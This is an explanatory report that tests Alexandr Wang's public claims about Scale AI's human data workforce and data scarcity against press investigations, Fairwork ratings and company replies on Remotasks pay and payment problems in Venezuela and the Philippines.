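# Alexandr Wang's Public Statements on Scale AI's Human Data Workforce, Compared with the Record

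## Scale AI, its two work platforms and Wang's role

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells training data to developers of artificial intelligence. It pays large numbers of people around the world, most of them freelancers, to produce and check that data. Alexandr Wang co-founded the company in 2016, at 19, and ran it until June 2025, when he left for Meta. In interviews, posts and talks, he argued that developers were running out of usable public text, that AI now lacked new human data, and that experts were taking over the work of producing it. Reporters, labour researchers and many of the workers have described the same work less favourably. Comparing these accounts requires knowing what the work consists of, who pays whom for it, and what Wang stood to gain when he spoke.

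### How a data job runs

Data labelling, also called annotation, means adding human judgements to data so that a model can learn from them. A job usually starts with something a model does badly. An AI developer picks a behaviour it wants to improve or measure, such as the correctness of the model's code or how it refuses requests. Buteau calls this step failure definition in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. The developer then orders data aimed at that behaviour. Scale's staff split the order into tasks small enough for one person to do alone, write the instructions and decide who may do the work. Workers called contributors do the tasks, and reviewers check the results and correct or reject the poor ones. Scale pays the contributors and delivers the batch, and the job ends when the developer accepts it.

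Scale stands between developers and contributors, who do not deal with each other. On a general marketplace for small online jobs, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, employers post their own tasks. *Humans in the AI loop*, a guide to the trade from the campaign group Privacy International, instead classes Scale among companies that only do data labelling. Such a company earns the difference between what the developer pays and what the contributors get, less its own costs. It does well when buyers value human data highly and people will produce it for low pay, at least until the low pay harms the quality of the data.

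In a simple task of the kind used to train chatbots, a contributor might see a question, such as why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and two answers that a model has written. Answer A gives the fridge's dry air as the cause. Answer B explains that starch in bread crystallizes faster at that temperature, and recommends freezing the loaf. The contributor picks B and types a reason: only B gives the right cause, and it adds useful advice. A reviewer checks that the reason fits the choice and the instructions, then passes the task.

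One such choice teaches a model almost nothing. With many thousands of them a developer can train a separate "reward model", which gives every answer a score, r. In the usual method the scores have to fit people's choices through this formula:

P(a person prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If the two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to choose either. If B scores 2 points higher, the chance that a person would choose it is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts the contributors' choices as well as it can, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The typed reason is not part of the formula, but it lets a reviewer tell a considered choice from a random one.

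Labelling a street photograph for a self-driving car is a different sort of work. The contributor draws a box around each object and picks its name from a list, such as pedestrian, cyclist or lane marking. Most objects have one right answer, and the right label for the others depends on the instructions. Privacy International's *Data labellers build AI in secret* uses the example of a person wheeling a bicycle across the road, since a car that mistakes the person for road markings may not stop. The job requires patience and a good grasp of the rules, but not a degree.

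Writing an expert solution requires specialist training or equivalent skill. A physicist might set a problem that the model gets wrong and then write out every step of the answer, which only someone with similar training can review. The model learns to imitate such examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Experts also do this with practical work. *First interview with Scale AI’s CEO*, published by Lenny's Newsletter in October 2025, lists among its topics how models learn from people building websites and debugging code.

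Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF are both part of post-training, the stage when developers make a language model useful and better behaved after it has learned from a large amount of text. The street photograph isn't used in post-training; it trains a vision system directly. People in the industry call all of this data work, so a remark about "our data workforce" can be true of the physicist but badly wrong about the person drawing boxes.

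### Remotasks and Outlier

Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025) estimates that its contractors number in the tens of thousands. Scale recruits and manages these contractors through separately named platforms.

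Remotasks, the first of the two platforms, started in 2017. VnExpress' *From MIT dropout to AI mogul* describes it as hiring affordable overseas labour for annotation. Wang's co-founder, Lucy Guo, helped to find the workers through Facebook groups. Early on, they mostly annotated images and other sensor data for cars. In 2019 Scale formed a local company, Smart Ecosystem Philippines, to run the platform in the Philippines.

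Outlier dates from 2023, according to *Is Outlier AI a Scam?*, a guide for prospective contributors from the privacy company DeleteMe. By then chatbots had created a demand for people who could judge prose, code and mathematics, and Outlier looks for contributors with degrees, professional skills or a command of a particular language. The division between the platforms is rough. For example, when Scale publicly explained Remotasks in September 2023, it opened with the importance of RLHF and did not mention cars.

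Contributors on both platforms are normally freelancers. Remotasks has paid by the task, Outlier mostly by the hour. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) described the Remotasks work as "flexible" and "gig-based", with a supply of tasks that varies with demand, and said most people did it part-time or to supplement a main income. Scale also wrote that its economists reviewed pay every quarter against local costs such as rent and healthcare, so the rate depends on the contributor's country as well as the task. More recently, the company told the British weekly Eastern Eye that contributors to its platform work in general choose when and how they take part. Some workers complained to the paper that tasks could disappear without notice. Both accounts fit an arrangement in which Scale has no duty to supply work and contributors have no duty to accept it, so they lose that income when a developer's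 order runs out.

Contributors cannot tell from either platform's name that the work is for Scale. In its September 2023 statement, the company said it set up Remotasks separately "to protect customer confidentiality". Critics say the separate name hid the link. The confidentiality argument has some merit, because carmakers and AI laboratories do not want outsiders to learn what they are building. Some of Scale's customers are publicly known, so a worker who knew that Remotasks belonged to Scale could make a fair guess at whose street images were on the screen.

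But Scale could keep a customer secret under its own brand by leaving the customer's name off the task. Privacy International describes Remotasks workers who have sworn secrecy and do not know what their tasks are for, which already protects the buyer. The separate name adds distance between Scale and the people who do its work, whether or not anyone at the company intended this.

The link is now public. Scale called Remotasks "our global platform" in 2023, and AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation into the trade in Outlier accounts, describes Remotasks as Outlier's sister company and part of Scale. The different names still make the evidence harder to follow. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New Oxford Report Sheds Light on Labour Malpractices* (2023) listed "Scale AI" among 15 platforms that had failed minimum standards of fair work, but many of the workers concerned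 would not have seen that name on their screens.

### From driving data to the Meta deal

Wang and Guo founded Scale in the summer of 2016 at Y Combinator, a Californian programme for start-ups. They had planned a concierge service for doctors, but Jared Friedman of Y Combinator told Goldman and Garfinkle that the founders spent most of that summer working out what to build instead. Scale sold its labelling to self-driving car companies, which had plenty of money and needed software that could tell a windblown plastic bag from a pedestrian. Cruise and Tesla signed up within months. Guo left in 2018.

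Scale began working on language models in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when it worked on some of the first RLHF experiments with the OpenAI team that later became the AI company Anthropic. It took a contract with the US Department of Defense in 2020, and in January 2022 it won a $250 million contract to give federal agencies access to its tools. In May 2024 it raised $1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Amazon and Meta. The deal valued Scale at $13.8 billion, which is rounded up in the title of Goldman (2024), *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*.

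Meta had been buying data from Scale since 2019. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in the company and hired Wang. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Goldman and Garfinkle, citing a source close to the negotiations, report that Meta will spend at least $500 million a year on Scale's data for five years; Scale's total revenue in 2024 was about $870 million. They also report that if Wang leaves Meta, Meta's shares in Scale will convert at a rate of 1.5, which would dilute the other owners and gives Wang a reason to stay.

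The deal damaged Scale's promise to favour none of the competing laboratories it supplied, a promise on which it had built its sales. Wang had said, "We're both neutral across the entire ecosystem." The Irish broadcaster RTÉ pointed out that customers might leave for fear that Meta would learn what its rivals were working on through Wang's seat on Scale's board. News outlets soon reported that Google and OpenAI planned to leave. About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14 per cent of its workforce.

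Jason Droege, previously the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. That September, Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reported his first public interview in the post, in which he described a company moving beyond labelling into AI applications and services, above all for governments. On 30 July 2026 Scale AI (2026) announced that Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, would succeed him. DeSouza started on 10 August. According to the announcement, Scale has two core businesses, data for the most advanced models and applications that run on them. The applications business is on course to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO*. In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that supplies data to AI laboratories. Business Insider broke the story, and Faisal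 then reported that Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the company was still investing in that business.

### Who was speaking, and when

Wang is now an executive at Meta, a large buyer of data, and still chairs the board of Scale, which sells it. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) described him as Meta's chief AI officer in October 2026. Scale's July 2026 announcement quotes him praising deSouza and identifies him as "Founder and Chairman of the Board".

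Before the Meta deal, Wang's fortune rested on his share of Scale, so he grew richer when investors and AI laboratories were persuaded of the value of human data. He owned about 15 per cent of the company in 2021, when a funding round that valued it at $7.3 billion briefly made him the world's youngest self-made billionaire. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's `AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) estimates that the Meta deal brought him cash and equity worth more than $5 billion.

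Until June 2025, Wang was selling the data he called scarce. In 2024 he told Fortune that nearly every major language model was "built on top of our data foundry". In the chip industry, a foundry makes chips to other firms' designs, so the comparison both described the AI field and advertised Scale to it. Scale's website advertises more directly. Its Remotasks statement, which is about pay and working conditions, is followed by the sales line "Ready to break through your data bottleneck?"

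An interest this large does not make Wang's claims false. He saw more orders for training data than almost anyone and had good reason to know what the laboratories were asking for. But his word alone is not enough to establish how scarce the data was or who was making it, and his concessions against his own interest deserve more weight than claims that helped him sell. His remarks since he moved to Meta need a different discount, because Meta gains if good data is cheap, while Scale gains if it is expensive.

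Wang did not make most of the later replies to criticism. Droege and Osborne spoke for the company, which also responded less directly through a study of annotators that Oxford Economics compiled on its behalf. The study, covered that December in Combs (2025), *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators*, reported that many annotators saw the work as a stepping stone to something better. The Remotasks statement of September 2023 is harder to attribute. Wang was chief executive at the time and answerable for it, but the byline is "The Scale Team", and its assurances about pay and satisfaction are the company's words.

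## Wang's own statements: human data as the limit on AI, and a workforce of experts

Wang explained his views most fully in 2024, around the time of Scale's $1 billion funding round, in his own announcement and in four long interviews. At least one interviewer, No Priors podcast co-host Elad Gil, had just invested in Scale.

### Why Wang thought data was running short

Wang traces the argument to a project in his dorm room at MIT. He recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with Scale AI CEO Alex Wang* (2024) that he took tutorial code for recognising objects in images, swapped in photographs of faces, and 12 hours later had a program that recognised emotions better than other methods. He had hardly changed the code, so he concluded that the data had in effect programmed it. He came to describe AI as having three pillars: compute (processing power), algorithms and data. He saw Nvidia and others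 working on compute and many clever people working on algorithms, but very few working on data.

By 2024 Wang thought AI developers were running out of data. In Schneider's interview *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he explained this "data wall" by saying that developers had used almost everything on the internet, and that the internet grows slowly. He told Stratechery that even a developer who trained on all the text humans have ever produced, including the low-quality text that any sensible developer filters out, would run out by 2027 or 2028.

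Wang wanted more than additional text of the same kind, because people publish their finished work but rarely the thinking behind it. A developer can get a financial analyst's spreadsheet but not the reasoning that went into it. Wang used "frontier data" to mean records of such reasoning and other complex material that was not available online. In George and Wang (2024), *Unlocking AI’s Future*, an interview for the venture capital firm a16z, he gave the example of looking something up, writing a short program and then drawing a chart. People do this easily, but the models of the time were bad at using several tools in a row. He blamed the lack of examples, because an agent (a model that carries out multi-step work by itself) has to learn what to do when it gets stuck and nobody had written that down.

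Wang thought synthetic data, which models write themselves, was useful but limited. He told Stratechery that it had "a pretty clear ceiling", since a model that learns from another model's output will struggle to surpass that model. He told Schneider it was a "one-time bump", because a developer might triple its data this way but would then get repetitive material. He preferred a hybrid, in which a model drafts an answer to, say, a hard moral question, and an expert criticises the draft a few times and then edits it. The expert works faster than they would alone and still adds something the model did not have.

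All this was his case for Scale as a "data foundry". Wang (2024) wrote, "Abundance is not the default; it's a choice," in *Scale’s Series F*, his announcement of the funding.

Wang made his strongest claim for human expertise on No Priors. The hosts brought up Med-PaLM 2, a medical model whose answers doctors had rated above the average physician's, and asked when human expertise would stop adding anything. Wang replied, "I think it's never." He said people pursue goals over a lifetime, while models learn from small pieces of human thought and cannot pursue a goal for long. He expected architectural breakthroughs to help a great deal but still saw a fairly fundamental limit.

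### Does progress need new data from people?

Wang argues that public text is finite, that new abilities need new data, and that people have to supply that data. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

His claim about text is sound. The research group Epoch AI estimated in June 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if their training sets kept growing at the same rate, and Wang's dates fall inside that range. But running out of text does not have to stop progress. Wang told Schneider that most of the gains since GPT-4's original training in 2022 had come from post-training, which uses far less data.

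Whether new abilities need new data depends on what counts as data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment with a model, R1-Zero, that had already learned from a large amount of text. DeepSeek gave it problems, many in mathematics and coding, whose answers a program could check. The model made many attempts, the program scored them, and training made the successful kinds more likely. At this stage DeepSeek used no worked solutions written by people. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

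That is well above the ceiling Wang described, and the reason is the checking. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on only 5 per cent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

which for 64 attempts comes to about 96 per cent. The program picks out the attempt that worked and the model learns from it. Wang's objection to synthetic data was that it contains no new information. This holds for a model copying another's unchecked output, but here the checker supplies the new information, by showing which attempts were right.

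Wang had partly allowed for this. He told Schneider that models would learn by practising in game-like environments, and that human experts would have to build them: "There's no free lunch". R1-Zero fits that description fairly well, since people wrote the text it first learned from and many of the problems it practised on. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the version it meant people to use, DeepSeek started with thousands of readable examples. These were largely produced by models and tidied up by human annotators, a combination Wang would have called hybrid data.

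A program can test whether code runs, but few subjects can be checked so easily, and no objective test can tell whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on the people who train AI, developers have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write tests for such work. One of them, Katya, had lost her marketing work to AI and took a job through Mercor, a competitor of Scale. Several hundred people on her project spent hours on each task, writing a question that a user might ask, an ideal answer, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal.

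This supports Wang's remark about expert builders better than it supports his forecast of ever-growing demand. Once an expert has written a good list of criteria, a laboratory can use it to train a model thousands of times without the expert. Wang told Stratechery that the laboratories were competing to get the biggest improvement from "every ounce of human brainpower". If they succeed, each improvement will take fewer hours of expert work, and total demand will grow only if the number of improvements they want rises faster than the hours needed for each one fall.

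AI laboratories have so far kept buying human-made data. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, relays an estimate from Time magazine that each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on it. Lu writes for a recruitment software company that has an interest in a high figure, so the estimate is a rough guide at best. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that in August 2026 start-ups were still paying white-collar professionals to teach models their jobs. OpenAI's behaviour is stronger evidence because it cost Scale money. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had begun winding down its use of Scale before the Meta deal and was looking elsewhere for more specialised data. Wang was right about the kind of data his customers would want, but one of the largest went to other suppliers for it.

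This spending does not prove Wang's "never". He said it because models could not pursue long goals, which was true in 2024, but they have since become much better at long tasks. He had given a stronger reason two years earlier in Stanford eCorner's *Better AI Through Better Data* (2022), saying that all future AI systems would rely heavily on human insight because, at a minimum, people would need to check that the systems' results were sensible. That need could remain even after the models improve, since it comes from people wanting to stay in charge. But overseeing a system may take far fewer people than producing its training data, so this argument gives less support to the business of a company that sells data.

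### The budget example

Wang told Stratechery that Scale's revenue was 1 per cent of Nvidia's because AI budgets went mostly to compute. He expected data's share of those budgets to rise slowly if data limited AI more than compute did, and said that even an increase from 1 per cent to 5 or 10 per cent would be "a pretty incredible growth story for data".

On these figures, Scale's sales would grow five- or tenfold if total AI budgets stayed flat and the company kept its share of the data market. A month earlier, Wang had told Fortune (2024) that he expected annual recurring revenue of $1.4 billion by the end of the year. Five to ten times that is $7 billion to $14 billion, or twice as much if AI budgets also doubled.

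Wang starts from Scale's revenue as a percentage of Nvidia's, which compares two suppliers rather than two kinds of spending and so leaves out the other companies that sell data. Suppose a laboratory spends $97 million on Nvidia's chips and $3 million on data, of which $1 million goes to Scale. Scale earns about 1 per cent of what Nvidia does, as Wang said, but data already takes 3 per cent of the budget. If that share rises to 5 per cent and Scale keeps its third of the data spending, its sales grow to about $1.7 million. At 10 per cent they reach $3.3 million, which is good growth but a third of what Wang's version suggests.

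The real gap between the two percentages may be large. If Lu's figure is roughly right, three big laboratories together spend more than three times Scale's 2024 revenue of about $870 million. Both companies also sell to customers who are not building language models, which makes the comparison even less precise.

Demand had been rising when Wang spoke. Forbes reports that the commercial business pushed Scale's annualised revenue from about $250 million in early 2022 to $750 million in late 2023, mostly because AI companies wanted RLHF. Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million looks disappointing beside his forecast of $1.4 billion, though a fast-growing company's recurring revenue at the end of a year can exceed its sales for that year. Scale's later cuts to its data team might reflect weaker demand for human data, or only the customers it lost by selling half of itself to Meta.

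### From "almost anyone" to doctors and lawyers

Wang describes the workforce as becoming more skilled over time. In his account, the least skilled work was labelling driving data in Scale's first years, which people all over the world could do without much specialised knowledge. He told Stratechery that almost anyone could do this work well with enough effort, and compared the arrangement to Uber's broad market for drivers.

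Scale next took on government work. Few civilians can interpret images from military sensors, so Scale opened a facility in St. Louis and staffed it largely with people trained to read them. Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington’s AI whisperer* (2023) puts the planned initial staff at 200. Wang called this staffing a clear break from the worldwide workforce, and it persuaded him that nearly all labelling would eventually become specialised.

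For language models, Wang said, Scale now had to recruit in every language, field of study and type of job. On No Priors he listed PhDs, doctors and lawyers among the people whose data mattered most. He told Stratechery about process supervision, a method these experts use, which OpenAI published. A model solves a mathematics problem step by step, and a mathematician marks the step where it goes wrong and says why. This gives the model much more to learn from than a choice between two answers.

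He was frank about how hard such people are to organise. When he built the first version of Scale's app, he assumed that the rest would be easy once people were using it, which he later called "the most naive assumption ever". He found that training contributors, giving them the right incentives and maintaining the quality of their work made up about 70 per cent of the effort. He also presented this difficulty as a barrier that would keep competitors out.

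In the Stanford talk of January 2022, Wang's interviewer, Emily Ma, asked how Scale's taskers could label possible skin cancers when they were not experts in melanoma. Wang answered that Scale could train them. Its systems recorded which difficult cases each annotator got wrong and then showed them teaching material on those cases. He compared this to medical school, much of which he considered practice in recognising patterns. An ordinary annotator could therefore, at least in principle, become good at specialist work through Scale. By 2024 he was talking mainly about recruiting people who were already experts, and he did not explain what would happen to those who were not.

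His idea of the shortage had changed as well. In 2022 he said most companies had plenty of data that nobody had labelled. He was also enthusiastic about synthetic data, which Scale had used to help expand a medical image set with too few pictures of dark skin. In 2024 he said the missing data did not exist yet and synthetic data could not move the field forward by itself. These views are compatible, because making more pictures of a known condition is easier than teaching a model something no model can do. Still, each time he described a shortage that Scale was then selling a service to address, first labelling and then data production by experts.

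Wang spoke warmly of the experts on No Priors. He said there was an argument that producing good data has "near infinite impact", because even a small improvement to a model recurs every time someone uses it. The benefit does grow with use, but it is finite and many people share the credit. If a batch of data improves one in a million of a model's next ten billion answers, it improves 10,000 answers, and several hundred people may have worked on the batch. Their pay also need not reflect the size of the benefit. Wang granted that contributors had an obvious financial motive, then quickly moved on to their wish to use their knowledge to help humanity.

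Stratechery's interviewer asked whether the contributors were Scale's TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Wang said "you could think about them as TSMC" and began to add that the analogy breaks down at some point. The analogy fails on bargaining power, because contributors accept or decline each task at the rate shown on the screen, while TSMC negotiates prices and long contracts with customers who cannot easily replace its factories.

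Wang told Stratechery a good deal about recruiting and managing contributors, but not what Scale paid them or how long their work lasted. An undated Scale AI job listing gave both, offering PhDs $50 an hour for at least three weeks, with the possibility of more work after that. The hourly pay is decent in most countries, but the work was too short-term to rely on for a year's income. Semafor found similar contract roles at around $40 an hour in 2023, and noted that someone labelling driving data in Venezuela might make only $1.

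### How many people

When Stratechery's interviewer asked for "a nice big round number" for everyone who helped Scale do its work, Wang gave the number of experts, "probably on the order of a hundred thousand people". The interviewer pointed out that there was also a lot of non-expert work. Wang agreed and described the company's history, but didn't give a number for the non-expert workers.

Other counts vary widely. Berber Jin's Wall Street Journal profile of Wang put the number of contractors at more than 100,000. The largest count comes from the European privacy group noyb, which filed complaints against Scale in October 2026 and announced them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

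| Date | Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Semafor | about 240,000 | People earning money on Remotasks |
| June 2024 | Wang, to Stratechery | about 100,000 | People doing expert work, mainly for language models |
| June 2024 | Stratechery's introduction | hundreds of thousands | All contributors |
| Undated | Jin | more than 100,000 | Data-labelling contractors |
| 2025 | Goldman and Garfinkle | tens of thousands | Contractors |
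| October 2026 | noyb | more than 900,000 | "Freelance" workers on Outlier |

The counts in the table cover different platforms, and most do not specify a period, so they should not be read as a growth curve. A person who signed up, did one task and never came back might be in one count and missing from another. Mercor gave a clearer measure when it told 凤凰网 that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If only 5 per cent of noyb's 900,000 were active in a given week, that would be 45,000 people, so both noyb's figure and the estimate of tens of thousands could be right.

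The 900,000 figure also has less support than the number of outlets repeating it might suggest. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) and Carrer's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) both report it, but both are articles about noyb's complaints, published the day noyb filed them. Carrer adds that most of the 35 European workers interviewed for a related study held degrees. This fits Wang's account of a move towards educated contributors, although 35 people in Europe cannot represent a workforce of that size.

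Wang's 100,000 experts would have been a minority of Scale's contributors in 2024 if Remotasks still had anything like the 240,000 people it had in 2023. He may still have been right about the business, since Fortune reported in May 2024 that generative AI accounted for about 90 per cent of it. His description of where the work was heading reflected what customers were paying for, but a large part of the workforce could have been doing other work.

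## Remotasks: press investigations, an outside rating and the replies

Most of the non-expert workers Wang did not count used Remotasks. Workers told reporters about wages below $1 an hour, late or missing payments, and people who lost their accounts after complaining. Scale replied that it paid a living wage and that most workers were satisfied.

### What cheap labour was worth to Scale

Cai (2023) reported in an April Forbes profile, *How Alexandr Wang Turned An Army Of Clickworkers*, that many Remotasks workers earned less than $1 an hour. Early employees put the average at pennies an hour. Cai did not say how many workers were interviewed and cited no pay records for these figures, so they are hard to test.

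The profile has better evidence of what Scale gained. In early 2018 the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was about 65 per cent. Scale then used outside agencies to find enough labellers, and by the last quarter the margin had fallen almost to 30 per cent. Scale made Remotasks a priority and set up at least a dozen facilities in Southeast Asia and Africa to train workers. By mid-2019 the margin was 69 per cent, according to an investor pitch deck that Forbes saw. Lower pay may not explain all of the recovery, because Scale also stopped paying the agencies' profit and may have improved its software.

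Wang told Cai that the workers were "very, very important to the process of building powerful AI systems". When CNN asked him two months later how many there were, he declined to confirm a number and said he believed in AI that "enables the collective expertise of as many people as possible". Neither answer is about pay. Even if labelling is essential to AI, each labeller can be easy to replace, and that replaceability sets the wage. The company did answer Cai on pay, saying it was committed to "a living wage".

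### Pay in Venezuela and the Philippines

Scale began recruiting in Venezuela in 2019, during the country's economic collapse. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) describes Remotasks Plus, a programme that from early 2020 offered invited workers extra training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. Many found that the system undercounted their hours. After a few months, the programme stopped paying for time beyond 60 hours a week. Scale cut the bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme that April.

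Many workers said they never got their final payment. Matt Park, Scale's senior vice president of operations, replied that company records showed "no outstanding payments or pay-related support inquiries from this program". But one worker showed the magazine screenshots of an eight-month dispute with customer service, which ended when the agent marked it as resolved without paying her. The screenshots contradict Park's statement, though he may have accurately reported records that were wrong.

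The Philippine evidence is more extensive. For *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (2023), The Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks freelancers, and all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. The reporters also saw payment records, financial statements and an internal messaging platform where supervisors often announced late or missing payments, several times a month on some projects.

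Charisse, 23, told the Post that she spent four hours on a task priced at $2 and that Remotasks paid her 30 cents, or 7.5 cents an hour. The minimum wage in the Philippines was $6 to $10 a day depending on the region, or 75 cents to $1.25 an hour over an eight-hour day. She earned at most a tenth of that, and even the full $2 would have been below the minimum, at 50 cents an hour.

Jackie, 26, expected $50 for three days' work, or about $17 a day, well above the minimum. He got $12, or $4 a day. Charisse's task paid too little for the time it took her even before the cut, whereas Jackie's pay would have been decent if Remotasks hadn't reduced it. Raising the rates would have helped her more than him. The Post also notes that taskers sometimes earned more than the minimum.

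Taskers said they could at first earn up to $200 a week, but that rates plunged in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela. Screenshots of project assignments support their account. A former employee of Scale's Philippine company, who gave only his nickname, Doy, said pay on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than 1 cent. The projects probably differed, since a task can be anything from one click to hours of labelling and a drop that large is hard to believe for identical work.

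The expansion only partly explains the fall, since Scale had already been recruiting Venezuelans for two years and was cutting their bonuses too. Still, a company that can send the same task to several countries has little reason to pay more than workers in the cheapest one will accept. The owner of an outsourcing firm that had worked with Scale's Philippine company called this a "race to the bottom".

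Scale's spokesperson, Anna Franko, told the Post that delays or interruptions to payments were "exceedingly rare". The interviews don't refute her by themselves, because having a problem once is different from having it often. Suppose a tasker is due one payment a week for two years, and 3 per cent of payments go wrong at random. The chance of at least one problem is

1 − 0.97^104

or about 96 per cent, close to the Post's 34 out of 36. So the interviews are compatible with most payments arriving properly, though 3 per cent would hardly be "exceedingly rare". The true rate could also be lower, if people with a grievance were readier to talk. The internal notices are harder for Scale to dismiss, since supervisors wrote them for the workers and not for a reporter.

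Franko also said that Scale had multiple channels for questions and that trained specialists reviewed pay disputes. Joseph, a tasker, said he lost access to his account in 2020 the day after he confronted a supervisor about unpaid tasks. According to Doy, executives sometimes had staff tell freelancers that the company was working on payment problems when it was not. A company that sells accurate labels needs to reject bad ones, and Remotasks reserved the right in its terms to withhold payment for inaccurate work. But workers who cannot get an explanation or an appeal cannot tell whether a rejection was fair.

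Scale describes the work as flexible, a description that fits people labelling images at home better than the roughly 900 taskers who worked in shifts in one building in Cagayan de Oro. The Philippine company paid more than $2 million in rent in 2021.

### One point out of ten

Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, rates platforms on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform can earn two points for each principle, but it can get the second point only if it has the first. The researchers read contracts and policies, ask managers for evidence and survey workers. Fairwork (2023) surveyed up to 60 workers on each global platform and did not aim for a representative sample.

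Remotasks scored one out of ten in these July 2023 ratings. It had scored two in Fairwork (2022), the rating that Cai cited, and it scored two again in Fairwork (2025).

| Ratings | Score out of 10 | What the points were for |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | Managing the supply of work; a fair process for penalties and appeals |
| 2023 | 1 | Managing the supply of work |
| 2025 | 2 | Managing the supply of work; reducing health and safety risks |

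*Scale / Remotasks (Cloudwork)*, Fairwork's page on the platform, explains that a missing point means Fairwork lacked verifiable evidence. It does not mean that Fairwork proved harm. The rules also make points hard to get. Under the 2025 rules, a platform earns the first point for pay only if clients cannot avoid paying, payments arrive within an agreed time, and workers can choose a recognised national currency and withdraw their money regularly. A platform that met only three of these four conditions would get no points for pay, whatever its rates. In 2023 Appen, another data-work platform, showed Fairwork a minimum-wage policy but could not get the point for it because it had not earned the first one.

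The zero for pay therefore does not show that Remotasks paid less than the minimum wage, but it is some evidence of it, because Scale knew what it had paid and had good reason to produce proof if the figures were favourable. The points Remotasks did get are also limited evidence. Its 2023 point was for a team that looked at workers' profiles and suggested jobs to them, which does little to help workers when no jobs are available.

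Fairwork's closest figure for hourly pay on Remotasks is an average of $2.15, for 250 workers on five data-work platforms including it in 2023. The workers lived in 51 countries, so the average is a poor guide to Remotasks pay in any one of them. They spent over a quarter of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for work and taking qualifying tests, and the average would be about $2.92 if only paid hours were counted. A company that reviews only its task rates will therefore overestimate what workers earn per hour when unpaid time is included.

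By 2025 Remotasks had made 11 changes that Fairwork counted as improvements, more than any other platform except Egypt's Elharefa. It moved workers to a second project when their first ran out, promised 30 days' notice of contract changes, and explained how people who lost their accounts could appeal. It also described a base payment for the time spent loading and reading a task.

Scale complained that the rating was still "overly subjective in key areas" and did not capture its progress. The second complaint is fair, since a platform gets no credit for meeting most, but not all, of the conditions for a point. But Remotasks still had neither of the points for pay, and Scale's comment included no figures for what workers earned.

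### Scale's statement and its survey

Scale AI published its statement about Remotasks on 7 September 2023, ten days after the Post's investigation. The company said there were often "misunderstandings and mischaracterizations" about the work and how Scale paid for it. Besides the quarterly pay reviews, it cited a partnership with the Global Living Wage Coalition, which estimates what workers need for a decent life in different places. It did not mention late or missing payments, the main complaint in the Post.

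A living-wage benchmark helps a worker only if the company correctly estimates how long each task takes and then pays in full. If Scale had expected Charisse's $2 task to take an hour, its economists would have recorded a rate of $2 an hour, well above the local minimum. The task took her four hours, and she received 30 cents. Scale could therefore have set its rates carefully and still left many people earning far less than it intended.

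Scale also reported an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers worldwide. Nearly 75 per cent rated their satisfaction with the platform at 4 or 5 out of 5, and over 80 per cent gave its flexibility the same ratings. This is good evidence that thousands of people liked the work, which readers of the press investigations might not have guessed. More than 1,000 respondents rated their satisfaction at 3 or lower.

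Scale didn't say how it chose the workers it surveyed or what share of them replied, and people who had quit or lost their accounts may never have received the questions. If Scale had picked 5,000 workers at random and all of them had replied, the 75 per cent would be accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points, but a large sample doesn't correct for leaving out people who left. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 workers are still active and 75 per cent of them are satisfied, while only 25 per cent of the 4,000 who left would say the same. A survey of active workers would give 75 per cent, but the figure for all 10,000 would be 55 per cent.

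Scale published no earnings figures from the survey and no separate score for satisfaction with pay. Satisfaction also depends on what other work is available. Paul, a university graduate in Cagayan de Oro, told the Post in July 2023 that he had decided to quit over missing payments. A month later he was still on the platform because he did not know where else to go. Someone in his position might rate the platform highly without being well paid if the alternative was no income.

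### Questions from Congress

On 13 September 2023, four senators and four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Wang and eight other chief executives about data workers. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2023), cites the Post and Fairwork. Most of its remaining evidence is about other companies, so it adds little to the case against Scale.

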